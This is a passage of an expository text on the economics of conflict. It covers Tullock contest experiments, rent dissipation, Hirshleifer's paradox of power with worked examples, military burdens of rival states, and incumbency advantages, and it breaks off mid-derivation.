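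Millner and Pratt ran the first experimental test of Tullock's model in 1989. In the lottery contest (m = 1), two players together spent 56 percent of the prize, modestly more than the predicted 50 percent. In the more decisive contest (m = 3), they spent 84 percent, far below the 150 percent that the formula gives and also below the 100 percent of the mixed equilibrium.

Later experiments with the lottery rule found much larger effects. Sheremeta's 2013 survey, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reports that participants in the median experiment bid 72 percent more than the equilibrium predicts. In a two-person contest for a prize of 100, this would mean bids of about 43 each instead of 25, for a total of 86. With four people, the same excess would raise the total from the predicted 75 to 129, more than the prize is worth. Participants in the same position also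 bid very different amounts, although the theory predicts equal bids.

Sheremeta reviews several explanations for overbidding. People may make mistakes, misjudge probabilities, enjoy winning for its own sake, or care about doing better than the others. Another explanation is that overbidding barely reduces the expected payoff. Against a rival who bids 25, raising a bid from 25 to 35 lowers it only from 25 to about 23.3, a loss that is hard to notice when luck decides each round. The joy of winning could also explain the pattern, but only if it were strong. Equilibrium effort is proportional to the value of the prize, so a 72 percent excess requires winning itself to be worth 72 on top of a prize of 100.

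Some of the excess spending seems to come from confusion about an unfamiliar game. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, compared a standard experiment with the same contest presented as a raffle. In the raffle, people started with significantly lower bids and moved faster towards the bids that would maximize their expected earnings. The experimenters found the same pattern on two continents.

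Overbidding also tends to be worse with more rivals. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, re-examined pooled data from 30 Tullock contests, in which earlier researchers had found that the rate of overbidding rises with the number of contestants. (It also depends on how many tokens people have to bid with, first rising and then falling as their endowments grow.)

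Overconfidence can help to explain how the number of parties affects spending. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies parties who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. It finds that more overconfidence raises effort when overconfidence is low relative to the number of parties and reduces effort when it is high. The rule for the best effort shows why. Suppose that m = 1, the prize is 100 and each party believes that its own effort counts double. Extra effort seems most worthwhile when the chance of winning seems even. With ten parties, each believes that its chance is 2 in 11 rather than 1 in 10, which is closer to even, so each spends about 15 instead of 9, and the total is 149. With two parties, each believes that its chance is two-thirds rather than a half, which is further from even, so each spends 22 instead of 25. The paper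 also finds that overconfidence draws more parties into the contest.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to governments and large firms. They can pay analysts to work out the odds, but they rarely get to practise the same contest for many rounds, and their leaders may be more overconfident than students are. The prizes in experiments are also small, and the model of Dickson and colleagues predicts the most overspending when prizes are small. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, concludes that most of the theory's predictions about what happens when conditions change hold up in the laboratory, even though people bid too much. One of these predictions is that contestants who are far behind become discouraged.

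### What counts as waste

Some of what a party spends on a contest is transferred to someone else rather than lost to society. Building a patrol boat uses up steel and labour, but when a company pays an official for a licence, the money only changes hands. The same is true of Tullock's lottery, because the ticket seller keeps the money. But a job that brings in bribes is itself a prize, and if people spend years competing for it, that effort is a loss to society.

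Which spending is counted as a social cost can determine the result. Hillman and Ursprung criticize Gary Becker's models of interest groups, which treated money spent on political pressure as a private cost but not a social one. With that cost left out, Becker concluded that political redistribution was efficient. By contrast, Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller counted firms' advertising as rent seeking in 1978, and their estimates of the social cost for the United States and Britain were very high.

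Effort can also make the prize bigger. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, gives several examples. Lawyers' work in a lawsuit may help the court reach the right decision. When regulators fixed American air fares, airlines competed by offering lavish service, which passengers enjoyed. In a race for a monopoly on a new technology, the eventual winner may profit from what all the competitors discovered. Each party then still has the usual reason to spend too much, but also a reason to spend too little, because its rivals may benefit from its work.

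In Chung's model, total effort z produces a prize R(z), which grows more and more slowly as effort increases. The contestants as a group do best when z maximizes the surplus, R(z) - z. Chung proved that under the lottery rule their total effort always exceeds this level.

At m = 1, a party's share of the prize equals its share of total effort, so its net payoff is that same share of the surplus. At the total effort that maximizes the surplus, a small increase in one party's effort barely changes the surplus but gives that party a larger share of it. Every party therefore wants to spend a little more, and their combined effort exceeds that total.

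In Chung's example, with the amounts multiplied by 100, the prize is 20 times the square root of total effort. The surplus is largest, at 100, when total effort is 100 and the prize is 200. Two competitors together spend 225, which raises the prize to 300 but cuts the surplus to 75. Ten together spend 361 on a prize of 380, leaving a surplus of 19.

The usual dissipation rate is misleading here because even at the best level of total spending, where nothing is wasted, the parties spend half of the prize's value. Chung therefore measures waste as the fraction of the best possible surplus that the contest destroys. By this measure, two competitors waste 25 percent and ten waste 81 percent, compared with usual dissipation rates of 75 and 95 percent.

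Chung's conclusion depends on the decisiveness parameter, m. In his example, the parties spend exactly the right amount at m = 0.5 and too little below that. At m = 0.25, two competitors spend only about 56 and have a surplus of 94. A weak link between effort and reward can be an advantage when the effort is useful.

Chung's measure of surplus also counts only the contestants. If a technology race produces large benefits for customers and for firms in other industries, the total spending that is best for society is higher than the total that is best for the racers, and spending that looks excessive by his measure may be too low. Corchón distinguishes a fight over monopoly rights, which a planner who cares about welfare would stop, from research and development, which the planner might subsidize. A technology race can contain some of each, because some money may go to better designs that could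 benefit many people and some to blocking a rival's access to materials, which benefits only the party that spends it.

### The prize and present resources

Rent dissipation compares spending with the value of the prize. For a resource that nobody can use yet, this should be its present value. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a seabed that will be worth 100 in thirty years is worth about 23 today, and under the lottery rule two countries would spend about 6 each to compete for it rather than 25. (They can also destroy part of its value by claiming it too early, a loss that does not show up as effort on strength.)

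The dissipation rate measures spending as a share of the prize, not of the parties' current resources. Two countries that each spend 25 competing for a seabed worth 100 dissipate half of the prize. That spending takes 2.5 percent of their resources if each has 1,000, and all of their resources if each has only 25.

The share of the prize spent on winning it can differ greatly from the share of current resources spent when the prize is much larger than the present economy. Suppose two countries with resources of 100 each compete for future wealth worth 10,000 today. Under the lottery rule, each would like to spend 2,500, but in the simple model each can spend only its 100. Together they dissipate only 2 percent of the prize, but they have nothing left to live on. Real countries would stop well before that point, because people value food and shelter more as they run short. The countries could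 spend more than they have if lenders accepted the prize as security, but lenders would have to consider that one country will probably lose and be unable to repay.

World military spending as a share of GDP compares effort with current output, so it does not show whether armies cost more or less than what they protect or threaten is worth.

In Hirshleifer's model, the effort spent on winning is better measured as a share of present resources than as a share of the prize, because the prize shrinks as effort rises. The two valleys use half of their labour for guarding, which is equal to 100 percent of the prize, the harvest left to divide.

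## Why the weaker side spends proportionally more

The two valleys that divided their labour between farming and guarding were the same size. When one side starts out richer, conflict often doesn't improve its relative position, even though it can post more guards. Hirshleifer showed this in his 1991 article on the paradox of power, and his introduction to *The Dark Side of the Force* asks whether, through conflict, "the rich become richer and the poor poorer". *The Paradox of Power*, a later chapter by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), explains that poorer contenders have a rational motive to fight harder, by investing a larger share of their resources in the conflict.

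### Hirshleifer's model

Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations of the 1991 model. Each side divides its resources R between productive work, E, and effort, x, so that R1 = E1 + x1 and R2 = E2 + x2. The work of the two sides combines into a total income:

I = A · (E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

Here A is the general level of productivity, and s measures *complementarity*, or how much each side's work raises the value of the other's. Nations that trade closely with each other have a high s. At s = 1 the two outputs simply add up, as they did for the valleys.

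All income goes into a common pool, so each side keeps its own output only by winning it back. The ratio form determines each side's share of the pool.

Take the additive case, with s = 1 and A = 1, and let Q be the pool, which equals R1 + R2 - x1 - x2. Party 1's income is p1 · Q. As in Tullock's model, one more unit of effort raises its share by m · p1 · p2 / x1, which is worth Q times that amount. The same unit takes one unit out of the pool, but party 1 bears only its own share of the loss, p1. At the best effort the gain equals the loss, and the same reasoning holds for party 2, so

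x1 = m · p2 · Q and x2 = m · p1 · Q

Under these two rules, the side with the smaller share makes the larger effort, but under the ratio form, the larger effort earns the larger share. Both can be true only if the efforts are equal and each side gets half. Resources enter the rules only through the size of the pool, which is the same for both sides.

Let R be the average of R1 and R2. With equal efforts, the pool is 2(R - x), and half of it is R - x, so x = m(R - x). Solving for x gives

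x = m · R / (m + 1)

Each side ends up with R / (m + 1). Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the same result.

Suppose that m = 1 and that the two valleys have 200 and 100 units of labour. Each spends 75 units on guards, half the average of 150. That leaves the larger valley 125 units for farming and the smaller 25, which together produce a harvest of 150. Each valley takes 75, even though the larger began with twice as much labour. The smaller valley has spent 75 percent of its resources on the struggle and the larger only 37.5 percent.

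Greater decisiveness (m) makes both valleys spend more on fighting, but they still spend equal amounts. At m = 0.5, each valley spends 50 and ends up with 100. At m = 2, each spends 100, which is everything the smaller valley has, and ends up with 50.

### Why equal proportions do not last

Suppose each valley first puts half of its labour into guards, 100 in the larger and 50 in the smaller. The harvest is then 150, of which the larger valley takes 100 and the smaller takes 50. If both kept this allocation, the contest would preserve the original two-to-one inequality.

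But the smaller valley can do better. If it moves one more unit of labour to guarding, it gains about 0.67 from its larger share. The harvest shrinks by one, but the smaller valley was getting only a third of it, so it loses only about 0.33. The larger valley would gain about 0.33 from an extra guard and lose 0.67, so it does better by sending some guards back to the fields.

The smaller valley gives up little by farming less, since most of what it grows goes to its neighbour anyway, and it can take from its neighbour's large harvest. The larger valley produces most of the harvest and has less to take from its neighbour. It does best to put extra labour into farming, because it will get a good part of the added harvest.

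The poorer side can spend proportionally more without being braver or caring more about the outcome. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) introduces the paradox with the defeat of a larger nation in Vietnam. Both valleys value a unit of harvest equally, but the war was probably worth far more to North Vietnam than to the United States. Unequal stakes can also explain why a small country fights harder, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations from a single war.

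The smaller valley also ends up worse off in this example. If each valley could keep what it grew without guards, they would have 200 and 100. The contest leaves them with 75 each. The paradox is about relative position, which the smaller valley improves here because it loses 25 while its neighbour loses 125.

### The strong and weak forms

The two sides can make equal efforts only if the poorer side has enough resources. Suppose the valleys have 400 and 100, again with m = 1. The average is 250, so the formula gives an effort of 125 each. The smaller valley has only 100, so it puts everything into guards and grows nothing.

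The larger valley then chooses x to maximize the amount it takes from the harvest, which it alone produces: x / (x + 100) · (400 - x). The best x is about 124, which leaves a harvest of about 276. The larger valley takes about 153 and the smaller about 124, so the initial advantage of four to one shrinks to about 1.24 to one.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that Hirshleifer distinguished two versions of the paradox. In the *strong form*, sides with different resources end up with equal incomes, as the valleys with 200 and 100 do. In the *weak form*, incomes remain unequal, but less so than resources, as with 400 and 100. In the additive model, the strong form holds only if the poorer side has at least m/(m + 2) times the resources of the richer one, which is a third at m = 1 and a half at m = 2.

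The table shows both forms for m = 1 and a poorer side with 100. The percentages are shares of each side's own resources.

| Resources of the richer side | Its effort | Effort of the poorer side | Final incomes, richer and poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 50 and 50 |
| 200 | 75 (37.5%) | 75 (75%) | 75 and 75 |
| 300 | 100 (33%) | 100 (100%) | 100 and 100 |
| 400 | 124 (31%) | 100 (100%) | 153 and 124 |
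| 1,000 | 232 (23%) | 100 (100%) | 537 and 232 |

As the gap in resources grows, the richer side spends more in total but a smaller fraction of what it has. When the richer side has more than three times the poorer side's resources, the poorer side ends up with more than the 100 it could have produced in peace. It then has a reason to refuse an agreement that would let each side keep its own output, even though the struggle uses up 45 percent of their combined resources when the richer side has 400 and 30 percent when it has 1,000.

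### What the common pool assumes

The equality is unusually strong in the additive model because total output is just the sum of what each party produces, and the parties contest all of it.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the equality need not extend to other kinds of production. With complementarity (s above 1), work is worth more where it is scarce, so the poorer side loses more by taking people out of production. With m = 1, s = 2 and resources of 200 and 100, the richer side spends about 81 and the poorer about 61. Their shares of income are 57 and 43 percent, compared with 67 and 33 percent of the original resources. The weak form of the paradox therefore holds but the strong form does not, and closer trade has helped the richer side keep part of its lead.

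The poorer side still spends a larger fraction of its resources in this example, 61 percent compared with 40 percent for the richer side. The same holds for any values of s and m at which both sides do some productive work. Despite this extra effort, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one once conflict is decisive enough, according to Durham and colleagues' 2008 chapter.

The common pool is the harder assumption to accept. A valley separated from its neighbour by a river can keep most of its crop whatever happens at the border. If each side can keep half of its output safe and only the other half goes into the pool, with s and m back at 1, the valleys with 200 and 100 spend 37.5 each, half as much as before, and end up with 137.5 and 87.5. The poorer side again spends twice as large a fraction of its resources as the richer side, but the ratio of their incomes falls only from 2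 to about 1.6.

A fixed prize is a more extreme case, because the parties risk only what they spend. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, covers two nations in dispute over an outside resource. Under the lottery rule, both nations spend the same amount, however rich either of them is, as long as each has at least a quarter of the value of the prize. If two countries with resources of 200 and 100 compete for a seabed worth 100, each spends 25, which is 12.5 percent of the richer country's resources and 25 percent of the poorer one's.

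The two sides share the seabed equally on average, but the gap in their wealth is still 100, as it was before the contest. They can expect to end up with 225 and 125.

The notes also consider a difference in fighting skill. If each unit of effort by the poorer nation counts for twice as much as its rival's, both nations spend about 22, and their expected net gains are about 44 for the poorer and 11 for the richer. The notes admit that the independence from wealth is less paradoxical than it looks, because the model assumes that skill has nothing to do with wealth. It also assumes that another unit of spending is equally costly to a rich and a poor country. (If the prize is so large that neither can afford a quarter of it, both spend everything, and the richer side keeps its lead.)

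So the claim about effort holds in more versions of the model than the claim about final income. In all these versions, a poorer side spends a larger fraction of its resources, provided it has enough for the effort the contest requires. How much of the gap it closes depends mainly on how much of the richer side's wealth it can compete for.

### How higher productivity can reduce a side's share

A side can be poor because it has few people or because each of them produces little. In the model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas use, either side can turn one unit of resources into one unit of effort, but the sides may differ in their productivities, β1 and β2, which are the amounts of output they get from a unit of resources.

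Suppose that two valleys have 100 units of labour each, and that a worker in the first grows four times as much as a worker in the second. Moving a worker to guard duty then costs the pool four units in one valley and one in the other. The earlier rules become

x1 = m · p2 · Q / β1 and x2 = m · p1 · Q / β2

Dividing one by the other and using the ratio form for the shares gives

x2 / x1 = (β1 / β2)^(1/(m + 1))

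With m = 1 and a fourfold difference in productivity, the less productive valley posts about 83 guards, twice as many as the other valley's 42. It wins two thirds of the harvest of 250, or 167, while the valley that grew most of the food gets 83. If property had been secure, the less productive valley would have had 100 and the more productive one 400.

Each valley does what it is comparatively good at. The second valley's labour produces little in farming, so it gives up little output by guarding instead. Garfinkel and Skaperdas contrast this with the standard economic result that people earn according to what they add to production when property is secure. In their model, the more productive side has the smaller chance of getting what the two sides produce.

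This also weakens the reward for invention. Suppose both valleys begin with a productivity of 1, and each spends 50 on guards and has an income of 50. If the first valley discovers a way to grow four times as much, its income rises by 33, but its neighbour's rises by 117. The inventor gets less than a quarter of the total gain and may decide that the research is not worth its cost.

The result depends on the better farming technique being no use for guarding. If it also made the first valley's guards four times as effective, the discovery would work like a fourfold increase in resources. As with the valleys that have 400 and 100, the inventor would end up ahead, with 153 against 124. Improvements in steel, engines or computing help armies as well as factories, so a country that becomes more productive will not necessarily lose power. It loses power only if its advantage in production grows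 sufficiently more than its advantage in fighting.

### The experiments of 1998

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested the model in 24 laboratory sessions with 279 participants. The participants chose how much to put into production, which increased the income available to both members of a pair, and how much to put into conflict, which increased their own share. They played up to 16 rounds. In some sessions the pairs stayed together, and in others partners changed at random each round.

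The experimenters had two sets of predictions, the first about whether people would fight at all. Cooperative players should have put nearly everything into production, which would earn the pair the most, while self-interested players should have reached the Nash equilibrium, in which both divert resources to conflict. The second set was about the paradox of power, which the experimenters tested by comparing two levels of decisiveness. In theory, a higher level should increase fighting, and the poorer side should gain on the richer one unless the level is high enough.

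The Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour far better than cooperation did. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, and Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, describe the 1998 results as support for the paradox of power. Clarke and Sopher report that greater decisiveness led to more conflict.

Still, the participants fought somewhat less than the equilibrium predicts. The shortfall was larger when partners stayed together, and larger in the sixteenth and last round than over the session as a whole. When one partner held back, the other tended to do the same. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people learning to cooperate, since fixed partners have time to reach an understanding. If participants had only been learning to correct mistakes, their play should have moved closer to the equilibrium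 by the last round.

Participants spent less on fighting than theory predicts, whereas people in Tullock contests usually spend more. A player who spends less in a Tullock contest keeps the savings, but in Hirshleifer's game the savings go into production for both players, so holding back is also a way to show goodwill. This also makes the game a conservative test of the theory, because participants mostly fought even though they had a visible way to cooperate and some inclination to use it.

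Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues later extended the game to see what happens after a fight. When the same people met repeatedly, they put considerably less into appropriation, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. These groups often went through substantial conflict first, and reaching peace required a costly signal. The average effort in a repeated contest may therefore match neither the pairs at peace nor the pairs still fighting.

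### Experiments with unequal budgets

Clarke and Sopher made the inequality explicit in an experiment at Rutgers University with 107 students. In some sessions, both members of a pair received five units in each round. In other sessions, one member received seven and the other three, and the computer chose who got more. Everyone then divided their units between a joint fund and a private fund. The two players bargained over the joint fund, to which the experimenters added one unit. If they failed to agree, a lottery gave the whole joint fund to one of them, with chances that depended on their private funds.

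Under the lottery rule, the theory predicts that each player puts three units into the private fund, whether they have seven, five or three. This is the strong form of the paradox, with the poorer player spending everything and the richer one spending 43 percent.

On average, the players with three units put in 2.12 and those with seven put in 4.38. The poorer players spent a slightly larger fraction of their units, 71 percent compared with 63 percent. At those averages, the poorer player would win the lottery about 33 percent of the time, barely more than their 30 percent share of the starting units. The experiment supports the claim that the weaker side spends proportionally more, but gives almost no support to the claim that it catches up.

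However, the design made it difficult for the poorer players to match the prediction. They were predicted to spend all three of their units, so any mistake could only lower their spending, and about half of them spent less. The richer players could err in either direction and had plenty of room to overspend, which people in contests tend to do. A small budget may prevent the poorer side from overspending while the richer side does it freely. The theory does not allow for this, because fully rational parties would not overspend.

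The opportunity to bargain may also have mattered, because players who expect to settle have less reason to prepare for a fight. The theory predicts that every negotiation will break down, but 40 percent of rounds ended without conflict. Clarke and Sopher could not determine whether players settled out of generosity or a dislike of risk.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2017), in *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, gave participants unequal access to productive resources and compared two ways of choosing the winner. In one version, the winner was random, with chances that depended on relative spending. In the other, whoever spent more won. According to Clarke and Sopher's summary, inequality fell in the version with luck and rose in the version without it. The model predicts this pattern, which means the amount of luck in a contest matters at least as much as the sides'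 starting positions.

Baik and colleagues varied only the budget. Their 267 participants at the University of East Anglia competed in groups of three for a prize of 180 tokens, over 25 rounds. Each player in a group had the same budget of 90, 180 or 540 tokens, depending on the session. The theory predicts a bid of 40 in every case, because the budget should not affect bids once it is large enough.

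| Budget | Average bid | Bid as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46 | 52% |
| 180 | 70 | 39% |
| 540 | 46 | 8% |

Players with larger budgets bid a smaller fraction of them, which fits the paradox. But as budgets grew, the amounts bid rose and then fell, which the basic theory cannot explain. To find out why, the experimenters gave another group of players a budget of 180 plus a fixed payment that they could not bid. These players bid less than those who had only the 180, and about as much as those with a budget of 540. The fixed payment apparently made them care less about winning.

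In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side fights harder because it gives up less output of its own by fighting. In this experiment, the poor seem to have fought harder for a different reason, which is that the prize meant more to people who had less. Baik and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Edward Miguel and co-authors, which found that income losses from lack of rain increased conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. Either reason could explain that finding, because a farmer whose crop has failed needs money more and also gives up less by leaving the farm to fight.

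Baik's experiment suggests that a very rich side may limit its spending for reasons unrelated to its rival. The players in each group were equally rich, however, so the experiment does not show what happens when a rich contestant faces a poor one.

### Military burdens of unequal rivals

A country's *military burden*, its military spending as a share of GDP, is the nearest equivalent outside the laboratory to the fraction of resources that a side spends. If the paradox holds between countries, the poorer of two rivals should usually have the higher burden.

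The two Koreas seem to be a good example. The Bank of Korea puts the North's national income at about one sixtieth of the South's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (2025), estimates that South Korea spent 2.6 percent of its GDP on the military. North Korea publishes no reliable accounts, but the US State Department's estimates for the 2010s were about a fifth of GDP. Even if the true figure is half of that, the North spends several times as large a share of its GDP on the military as the South does.

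Other rivals fit the prediction less well. The burdens in this table are SIPRI's estimates for 2024, except for North Korea.

| Rivals, richer side first by GDP at market exchange rates | Burden of the richer side | Burden of the poorer side |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea and North Korea | 2.6% | roughly 20% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 7.1% | 34% |
| India and Pakistan | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| United States and China | 3.4% | 1.7% |

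India's economy is about ten times as large as Pakistan's, yet the two countries spend almost the same share of GDP on their militaries. Pakistan's share is only slightly higher, so India still outspends it by about eight to one. The United States spends twice as large a share as China, although it is the richer country.

The American economy is larger than China's at market exchange rates, which makes the higher American military share a counterexample to the paradox of power. After correcting for lower prices in China, the Chinese economy is larger, and the same comparison supports the paradox. Because the result depends on the price measure, neither version is worth much as evidence. The model also has only two sides, while a national military budget covers every rival at once and leaves out what allies contribute. American forces have commitments in Europe and the Middle East, and China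 has to consider India as well as the United States. Ukraine's military spending of 34 percent of GDP does not include the weapons its supporters gave it, and South Korea can spend less because American troops help to defend it.

The Korean figures also do not fit the model's predictions for how much each side spends. With a resource ratio of sixty to one and m = 1, the additive model predicts that the North will spend all of its resources and the South about 11 percent of its own. Both spend far less. The obvious explanation is that most of what South Korea produces is not in a common pool. North Korea cannot take a share of it without winning a war, and a war would destroy much of it. A model in which most output is secure would predict lower spending, but one could then choose the secure fraction to fit almost any pair of countries.

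Several other causes would produce the same pattern as the paradox of power. An air-defence network or a nuclear programme has a minimum cost, which is a larger share of a small economy whatever the rival does. A government that relies on the army to stay in power may keep a large one even without a foreign enemy. Decades of high military spending can also make a country poor. By most accounts, North Korea was at least as rich per person as the South until around 1970, so its heavy military burden may be as much a cause of its poverty as a response to it.

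The Cold War was perhaps a fairer test, because the rivals were closer in size and each was the other's main concern. In the mid-1980s, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent around 15 percent of its output on defence, while the United States spent about 6 percent of a much larger economy. Their total spending was therefore close to equal, as in the strong form of the paradox. But the two countries had nothing like a common pool of income to divide, and the Soviet economy gained no income from matching American strength. Similar spending is therefore not evidence that the poorer rival narrowed the gap in wealth.

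## When the stronger side keeps or widens its lead

In Hirshleifer's model, the smaller valley catches up because it can post as many guards as its neighbour. The model also assumes that the two sides fight equally well, that their outputs simply add up, that neither minds risk, and that the result of one contest doesn't affect either side's strength in the next. If any of these assumptions fails, the richer side may keep or extend its lead.

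### A prize larger than both budgets

Under the lottery rule, two countries contesting a seabed worth 100 to each of them will each spend 25, even if one is richer, as long as both can afford it. As the prize grows, both spend more, until the poorer country runs out of money. The table shows the results when the countries have 400 and 100.

| Value of the prize | Effort of the richer side | Effort of the poorer side | Share of the richer side |
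|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 216 | 100 | 68% |
| 2,500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Up to a value of 400, the two countries spend the same. Above that, the poorer country would like to spend more but has nothing left, while the richer one keeps adding boats. At 2,500 and above, both spend everything they have.

Under the lottery rule, the richer side commits its whole budget only if the prize V is at least (R1 + R2)² / R2. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* give a simpler condition, that each budget is less than a quarter of the prize. This works for countries of similar size but is too weak for these two. If the prize is worth 2,000, the richer country's best response to an effort of 100 is about 347, so it keeps about 53 of its 400.

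Once both sides spend everything, their efforts equal their resources, and the ratio form gives shares in the proportion (R1/R2)^m. For a prize of 10,000, the countries with 400 and 100 can expect these amounts:

| Decisiveness (m) | Ratio of shares | Richer side | Poorer side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 9,412 | 588 |

Neither country has any other wealth left, so these amounts are also their final wealth. The original four-to-one ratio stays the same when m = 1, narrows when m is below 1 and widens when m is above 1. The poorer side cannot improve its position by fighting harder, because both sides are already spending all their resources on the fight.

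Together the countries spend 500, which is only 5 percent of the prize but all of their present resources.

The inequality grows if each country must set aside 50 for bare necessities. The richer country can then spend 350 and the poorer one 50, so the ratio of their efforts is seven to one instead of four to one.

### Higher decisiveness

The poorer side can also run out of resources in the common-pool model. The valleys with 200 and 100 units of labour post equal numbers of guards until m reaches 2, when the smaller valley has no one left to farm. If m rises further, only the larger valley can add guards.

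At m = 4, the larger valley posts about 117 guards against the smaller valley's 100, and their incomes are 54 and 29, a gap still slightly narrower than the original two to one. At m = 5, the larger valley posts 119 guards and the incomes are 57 and 24, so it has extended its lead. This happens once m exceeds about 4.3. Durham and colleagues note this exception to the paradox of power.

The smaller valley may also starve before it reaches this point. If it needs an income of 40 to feed its people, it survives at m = 2, where it gets 50, but not at m = 4. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) includes survival in the theory and finds that a system of independent rivals can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. A decisive contest can therefore end with one side controlling everything and the weaker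 side having no later contest in which to recover.

### Work that is worth more together

When the two sides' work is complementary, the poorer side loses more income by taking people out of production, so it has less reason to fight.

*The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) studies this more generally and finds that a larger endowment increases a party's share of income, while various improvements in its useful productivity reduce the share. For example, having more people and land would increase a side's share, while becoming better at farming could reduce it.

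Complementarity also lowers the decisiveness at which the richer side pulls further ahead. In Hirshleifer's equations with s = 2 and resources of 200 and 100, this happens at about m = 2.7 rather than 4.3. At m = 3, the larger valley posts about 114 guards and the smaller 88, and the larger takes 68 percent of the income, slightly more than its two-thirds share of the resources. Hwang's estimate for the Second World War, 3.42, lies between the two thresholds. At that value, the poorer side would gain on its rival if their outputs simply added up and lose ground if they depended on each other. (The estimate comes from battles, and the decisiveness of a whole war may differ.)

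### Risk aversion

Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that unequal sides make equal efforts only if they are risk neutral and there is no complementarity. If either assumption fails, the side with more resources is more likely to win.

A contest with an outside prize shows how risk aversion can have this effect. Suppose that doubling a country's wealth always adds the same amount to its wellbeing, so each unit matters more to a poorer country. The prize is 100 and the lottery rule holds. A country with 400 then spends about 25, almost the same as if it were risk-neutral, because losing 25 hardly affects it. A rival with 100 spends about 22 and has a 47 percent chance of winning. If the rival has only 50, it spends about 16, since losing even that would take almost a third of its wealth, and its chance falls to 39 percent. It still spends a much larger fraction of its resources than the rich country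 does, but it no longer matches the rich country's effort.

This effect of risk aversion requires the parties to have some wealth outside the contest. If all their output goes into a common pool and the winner takes it all, the winner gets the same amount and the loser gets nothing, whichever side started richer. Both sides then face the same gamble, so risk aversion gives them no reason to choose different efforts.

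The laboratory evidence is also mixed. The fixed payment in the experiment by Baik and colleagues lowered bids, even though extra wealth should have made the players more willing to take a risk.

### Unequal skill at fighting

In the basic model, guards from the two valleys are equally effective. If the richer side has better weapons or training, it can keep its lead without posting more guards.

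If m = 1 and each of the larger valley's guards is worth four of its neighbour's, the valley of 200 people now posts only 50 guards, while the valley of 100 posts everyone. The 50 guards count for as much as 200 ordinary ones, so the larger valley takes two thirds of the harvest of 150. The final incomes are 100 and 50, which keeps the original ratio of two to one even though the smaller valley commits all of its people to the contest and the larger one only 25 percent.

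Skill can also favour the poorer side. When an outside prize is so large that both sides spend everything, a country with a quarter of its rival's budget has an even chance under the lottery rule if its units are four times as effective. Small countries have sometimes had such an advantage, such as when fighting on their own difficult terrain. But wealth pays for research and training, so in a long rivalry the richer side probably tends to become more skilled.

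### When the gap decides

Under the ratio form, a side never gives up. If it did, its rival could cut its own effort to almost nothing, and the side that gave up could then win a large share with a small effort. Under the difference form, giving up can be the best choice, because a side that spends nothing still gets a share.

Hirshleifer gives an example with k = 0.04 in which the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side with the higher stake spends about 66 and the other spends nothing, which Hirshleifer calls *one-sided submission*. Their shares are 93 and 7 percent, and their net payoffs are 307 and 7. With the same stakes under the lottery rule, the two sides spend 64 and 16 and net 256 and 4, so both do better when the weaker side submits.

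The reason lies in the shape of the curve. At any pair of efforts, one more unit changes the share by the same number of percentage points whichever side spends it. A percentage point is worth 4 to one side and 1 to the other, while a unit of effort costs both of them 1. The two sides therefore cannot both be at their best effort while both are spending, and the one with less at stake drops out. (If extra effort becomes more expensive as a side spends more, both may keep fighting.)

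Submission is stable only if the stakes are far enough apart. With the higher stake still at 400, the other side would stop submitting once the prize was worth more than about 137 to it, because it would do better to exceed its rival's effort of 66 than to accept 7 percent. At least one side would then have to choose its effort at random. The weaker side in this example is the one that values the prize less, which need not be the poorer one.

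The difference form also increases the larger side's share when both economies, and their spending, grow at the same rate. Suppose two countries spend 20 and 10, with k = 0.04. The larger gets 60 percent. If both spend five times as much, the gap rises from 10 to 50 and the larger gets 88 percent. At ten times the original spending, it gets 98 percent. Under the lottery rule, its share would be 67 percent in all three cases.

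This conclusion holds only if k stays the same as the forces grow. If the role of luck grows with them, as it does with storms, k falls and the shares may not change.

### An advantage that passes to the winner

In the models so far, each contest ends with a division of the prize. In many struggles, the winner also gets an advantage in the next contest. A party that wins a civil war, for example, controls the army and the police when the next rebellion comes.

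In Mehlum and Moene's *Fighting against the odds* (2005), two groups fight every year for control of the state, which yields an annual rent G. The incumbent has a lower cost per unit of fighting capacity than the challenger. Mehlum and Moene call this advantage an *incumbency edge*, and whoever wins has it the following year. The lottery rule decides each fight. If the incumbent's unit cost is a ninth of the challenger's, the incumbent has a 90 percent chance of staying in power.

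The winner gets this year's rent and also starts next year as the incumbent. Let W be the total value of winning, and let q be the incumbent's chance of holding on. Under the lottery rule, a party's net payoff from a fight equals its chance squared times W. The incumbent therefore expects q²W and the challenger (1 - q)²W, and the difference between these comes to (2q - 1)W. This is what the edge will be worth next year. If d is the present value of one unit received next year, then

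W = G + d(2q - 1)W, so W = G / (1 - d(2q - 1))

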